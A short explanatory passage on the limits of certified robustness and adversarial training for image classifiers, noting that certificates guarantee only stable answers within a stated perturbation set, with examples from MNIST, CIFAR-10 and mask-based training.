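Both certificates guarantee only that the answer won't change. A classifier that mistakes a cat for a dog can have a valid certificate for "dog", and one that recognises the hospital instead of the disease can also have its predictions certified. The certificates also cover only the stated set of changes. The usual $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 allows changes up to about twelve times as long as the certified 36/255.

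Adversarial training has the same limit, and it doesn't prove that a network is robust. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained with a budget of 0.3 abruptly lost its robustness just beyond 0.3. Zimmerli and colleagues trained networks on pictures overlaid with coloured geometric masks. The resulting robustness extended to masks of new shapes but not of new colours.
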